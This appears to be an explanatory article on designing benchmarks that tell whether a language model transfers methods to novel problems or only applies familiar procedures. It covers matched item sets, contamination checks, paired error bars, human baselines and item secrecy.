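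A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence that they measured the intended ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

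A tester could check the claim that a model can solve school-level counting questions for which it has no ready method, in one attempt and without running code. The claim that it can "reason" would be too vague for this test. The designer should also decide beforehand how large a gap in performance between exercises and problems would matter. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, calls it best practice to document such plans before testing starts.

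For an open model such as Olmo 3, the training record can list the actual datasets. For most models it will contain little more than a cutoff date, so the designer can only presume which items are exercises. The designer can partly check this by testing the model on several variants of an item that require the same method, since a model that reliably solves them very probably has a method for them. No similar check can confirm that an item is a problem.

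### Writing a matched set

The sums of 1s and 2s already supply three of the four items in a set. The published item is to count the ordered sums that make 10 (89), the same-method variant is to count those that make 12 (233), and the changed-method variant is to count the sums that make 10 when order doesn't matter (6). For the new task, a designer might describe a staircase of ten steps with the fifth missing, and ask how many ways there are to climb it one or two steps at a time. The climber has to go from the fourth step straight to the sixth. There are 5 ways to reach the fourth step and 5 ways to get from the sixth to the top, so the answer is 5 × 5 = 25.

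An expert may solve this item by a more familiar method. The old recurrence still works if the count for the missing step is set to 0, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 0, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 25. The item therefore needs only the old method with one number changed, not the new idea the designer thought it needed. This is why the experts should name their methods and work without seeing the designer's solution.

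A better new task is to count how many of the 89 sums read the same backwards, such as 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1. The first half of such a sum determines the second. If there is no middle number, each half adds up to 5, which allows 8 sums. If the middle number is 2, each half adds up to 4, which allows 5 more. The middle number can't be 1, because that would leave 9 to divide equally, so the answer is 13. The solver still needs the counts from the recurrence, but also has to think of splitting the sum in half.

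Software can do some of this work. To rewrite Putnam problems, Hao and colleagues had a model reduce each step of a solution to a general label, such as "move terms", and then build a new problem with the same sequence of labels. Producing all 1,051 rewrites took under three hours. This approach produces same-method variants quickly, but it is less useful for new tasks, because following the steps of one solution doesn't rule out an easier one.

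### Duplicates and test conditions

Searching for duplicates is practical if the training data are open. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to convert 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings. If the data are closed, the designer can search the web and open datasets instead. A match there is a good reason to replace the task, but finding no match is weak evidence that the task is new to the model.

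A dispute about letter puzzles shows why the designer should fix the test conditions. In one puzzle, "abcd" becomes "abce", and the solver must change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm". Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to people and to three OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with normal and shuffled alphabets. On the simple puzzles, people still did well with shuffled alphabets, but the models' scores fell sharply.

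Lewis and Mitchell had reported a similar result in an earlier paper. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. Their explanation is plausible, but the version with code could also reason at length, while the version without it had to give only an answer. In the later study, Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. This shows that the models understood the alphabet, but not that they could keep track of positions throughout a puzzle.

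A designer can avoid this kind of dispute by giving the model the same tools and instructions for both kinds of item, and changing one condition at a time. The instructions also need a trial run on items that don't count towards the result. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items for such trials. With 200 expert-written pairs, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the real test, so it makes more sense to run the trials on published items, which are free.

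### An invented result

Suppose a designer has 200 matched pairs, each made up of an exercise (the same-method variant) and a problem (the new task). All the numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts each item once, with these results:

| | Problem right | Problem wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exercise right | 130 | 44 | 174 |
| Exercise wrong | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

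The model solved 174 of the 200 exercises (87%) and 136 of the 200 problems (68%), a gap of 19 percentage points. It solved only the exercise in 44 pairs and only the problem in 6. These 50 pairs account for the whole gap, since (44 − 6)/200 = 19%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. It works equally well for one model on paired items. Score each pair 1 if the model solved only the exercise, −1 if it solved only the problem, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.19. The average of the squared scores is 50/200, or 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.19² = 0.214. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033, or 3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 13 to 25 points. Treating the exercises and problems as two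 unrelated tests would give a wider interval, from 11 to 27.

The model also failed the partner problem for 44 of the 174 exercises it solved, or 25%. Hao and colleagues call this proportion the "capability-loss rate". Some of these failures will be due to chance, so the rate does not show that the model solved a quarter of the exercises by rote. To estimate how many failures would occur without a change of method, the designer can add a second variant of each exercise that uses the same method. If the model fails 10% of these after solving the first version, a loss rate of about 10% can be expected even when the method stays the same. The rewritten Putnam problems kept the original plan, yet the median loss rate was 70%, so a high rate on hard items is weak evidence that a model has memorised a procedure.

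Giving each item several attempts reduces the effect of chance. In one of Miller's examples, where the items range evenly from impossible to certain, averaging two attempts cuts the variance of a score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of items remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons of two models on the same questions, the variation between attempts is usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. Extra attempts are also much cheaper than extra items.

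The interval above assumes that the 200 pairs are independent, which they aren't if many of them use the same method. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 questions from *GSM-Symbolic* and recorded how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Part of this difference arose because 100 templates made up much of the available pool, so the draws overlapped heavily and the scores varied less. But the usual formula for independent questions would give about 3.4 points, which is far below 9.2.

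If the 200 pairs came from only 20 methods, with ten pairs each, the interval would have to be √(1 + 9ρ) times as wide, where ρ is the correlation between the gaps of pairs that share a method. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is about 1.7 and the interval runs from 8 to 30 points. The designer should therefore spread the pairs over as many methods as possible.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also show, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that standard formulas usually produce error bars that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. A test with 200 pairs is close to that limit, and a subset of 30 geometry pairs would be well below it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small tests, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

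### How hard are the problems for people?

Some of the 19-point gap may arise because the problems are harder for reasons unrelated to ready methods. To estimate how much, the designer can give both kinds of item to people who are new to both. Neither kind is an exercise for them, so any gap in their scores reflects a difference in difficulty. Suppose they solve 58% of the exercises and 50% of the problems, a gap of 8 points. If the extra difficulty also lowers the model's score by 8 points, about 11 of its 19 points remain to be explained.

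The human gap is also an estimate. Suppose its 95% interval runs from 2 to 14 points, or 6 either way. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, they combine to √(6.4² + 6²), or about 8.8 points, so the interval for the remaining gap runs from about 2 to 20 points. Since the people and the model answered the same pairs, the designer could also compare the two gaps pair by pair. This would narrow the interval if the pairs with the largest gaps for people also had the largest gaps for the model.

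However, different items may be hard for people and for models. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* on statistics for AI evaluation, question writers' difficulty labels on a science benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models. The labels may also have been poor guides to difficulty for people.

Subtracting 8 from 19 also assumes that a percentage point means the same everywhere on the scale. One could instead compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The people's odds fell from 1.38 to 1. The same proportional fall would take the model from 87% to 83%, so difficulty would account for only 4 of the 19 points, leaving 15. Neither calculation is clearly right, so a careful report would give both.

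Scores near 100% can hide a gap, because a change that halves the odds of success lowers a score of 50% to 33%, but a score of 98% only to 96%. In *SpaceAct* (2026), for example, ten leading models all solved both a four-disk Tower of Hanoi and a version in which the smallest disk can't move directly between the two outer pegs. The usual 15-move solution breaks this rule twice, so detouring through the middle peg each time gives a 17-move solution. These results show that the models could adapt the usual solution slightly, but not whether they would struggle with a bigger change.

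The results also depend on which people take the test. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested five computer-science PhD students, five computer-science undergraduates and five other undergraduates as separate groups, and warns against treating the result as a single human level. The designer of a problem-solving test should also ask people after each item whether they had seen anything like it. Each person should see only one item from a pair, or the first may help with the second.

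*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the model's. Few reports give this much detail. In an audit of 101 benchmarks that mostly test models on images, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit.

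A designer who can train the model can also train one copy on method A and another on method B, then test both on items for each method. If the model knew neither method beforehand, each item is an exercise for one copy and a problem for the other, so a gap between exercise and problem scores can't come from one set of items being harder. But this works only for models that outsiders can train, and it may be hard to find a school-level method that a model doesn't already know.

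### Reading the results

The table shows four invented sets of results and what they would support.

| Published item | Same-method variant | Changed-method variant | New task | Other evidence | Conclusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 94% | 92% | 31% | 12% | Most errors on changed-method variants use the old method, and people's scores hardly fall | Procedure only |
| 88% | 87% | 85% | 84% | The search found no duplicates, and the interval rules out a gap large enough to matter | Transfer |
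| 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | The search found duplicates of many new tasks | Cannot tell, because the new tasks may be exercises |
| 90% | 88% | 66% | 61% | People's scores fall by about as much | Cannot tell, because the new tasks may just be harder |

The model with the 19-point gap doesn't fit any of these rows neatly. It solved 68% of the problems, so "procedure only" would be wrong unless many of them were familiar after all. The 11-point gap that remains after the comparison with people is also weak evidence, since the true figure could be as low as 2.

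People also do better when they have a ready method, so even a clear gap would not show that the model has an unusual weakness. To compare the model with people, the designer needs a second group of people, who practise the exercise methods before the test. If they also show a gap of about 19 points, the model may not depend on ready methods any more than they do.

Concluding "transfer" takes more data than it might seem. Suppose the model had solved only the exercise in 25 pairs and only the problem in another 25. The gap would be zero, but the interval would still run from −7 to 7 points. If the designer had decided that a 5-point gap would matter, the test would need about 400 pairs to rule it out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits before the test to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. It also cites a finding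 that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 6 points should often be 10 to 15.

With results from many models, the designer can also check whether the problem score measures a separate ability. If it does, then on a test covering counting and geometry, models' problem scores in the two subjects should correlate more closely with each other than with their exercise scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea, which comes from psychology, to existing benchmarks. If the exercise and problem scores always rank the models in the same order, the test may be measuring one ability at two levels of difficulty, as California's two school tests may have done.

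An overall average would hide most of this. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models on office-style tasks in original and altered forms. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much on the altered ones. The benchmark had only 25 original tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Why the exercises stay in

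Exercises help to explain failures, so they are useful even in a test meant mainly to measure problem solving. A model may fail to count the sums that read the same backwards because it doesn't split them in half, or because it can't count the ordered sums of 4 and of 5. Two short exercises would distinguish these causes. In the invented results, the 20 pairs in which the model failed both the exercise and the problem are the best place to look for missing basic skills. A missing skill is less likely in the 44 pairs in which it failed only the problem, provided the exercise uses the same skills.

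Reliable routine work is also valuable in itself. A company that used a model with an 87% success rate to process invoices would get 13 of every 100 wrong. Schoenfeld values routine skills in students too, but points out that a test can reveal only the weaknesses it is designed to detect.

### Cost and secrecy

Expert time would probably be the largest cost. If each pair takes four hours to write, solve and check, which is only a guess, 200 pairs take 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. The human comparison can be much cheaper. Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and offered each $7 for 14 short puzzles, or 50 cents a puzzle. At that rate, 20 answers to each of 400 items would cost $4,000. Harder items would cost more, and for research-level mathematics, almost nobody may have the necessary background and still be new to both methods.

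Keeping the items private protects them from being used in training, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Mistakes in the problems matter especially because they can look like a failure to transfer. If 8 of the 200 problems had wrong official answers, that alone could produce 4 points of the gap. Outsiders also can't check whether a supposedly new task has an easy solution, as the staircase did.

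A designer can reduce this conflict by publishing a few complete sets as examples and letting independent experts inspect the rest in confidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly recommends that AI developers publish example items and describe their test conditions in detail. A neutral organisation could also run the test. In July, NIST (2026) started a voluntary programme that tests models on unpublished data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It began with three tests and results for one model.

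The reserve can help detect leaks. If the designer chooses at random which sets to hold back, the used and unused sets should be about equally hard. A later model that does much better on the used sets than on the unused ones has probably trained on the used sets or on something close to them.
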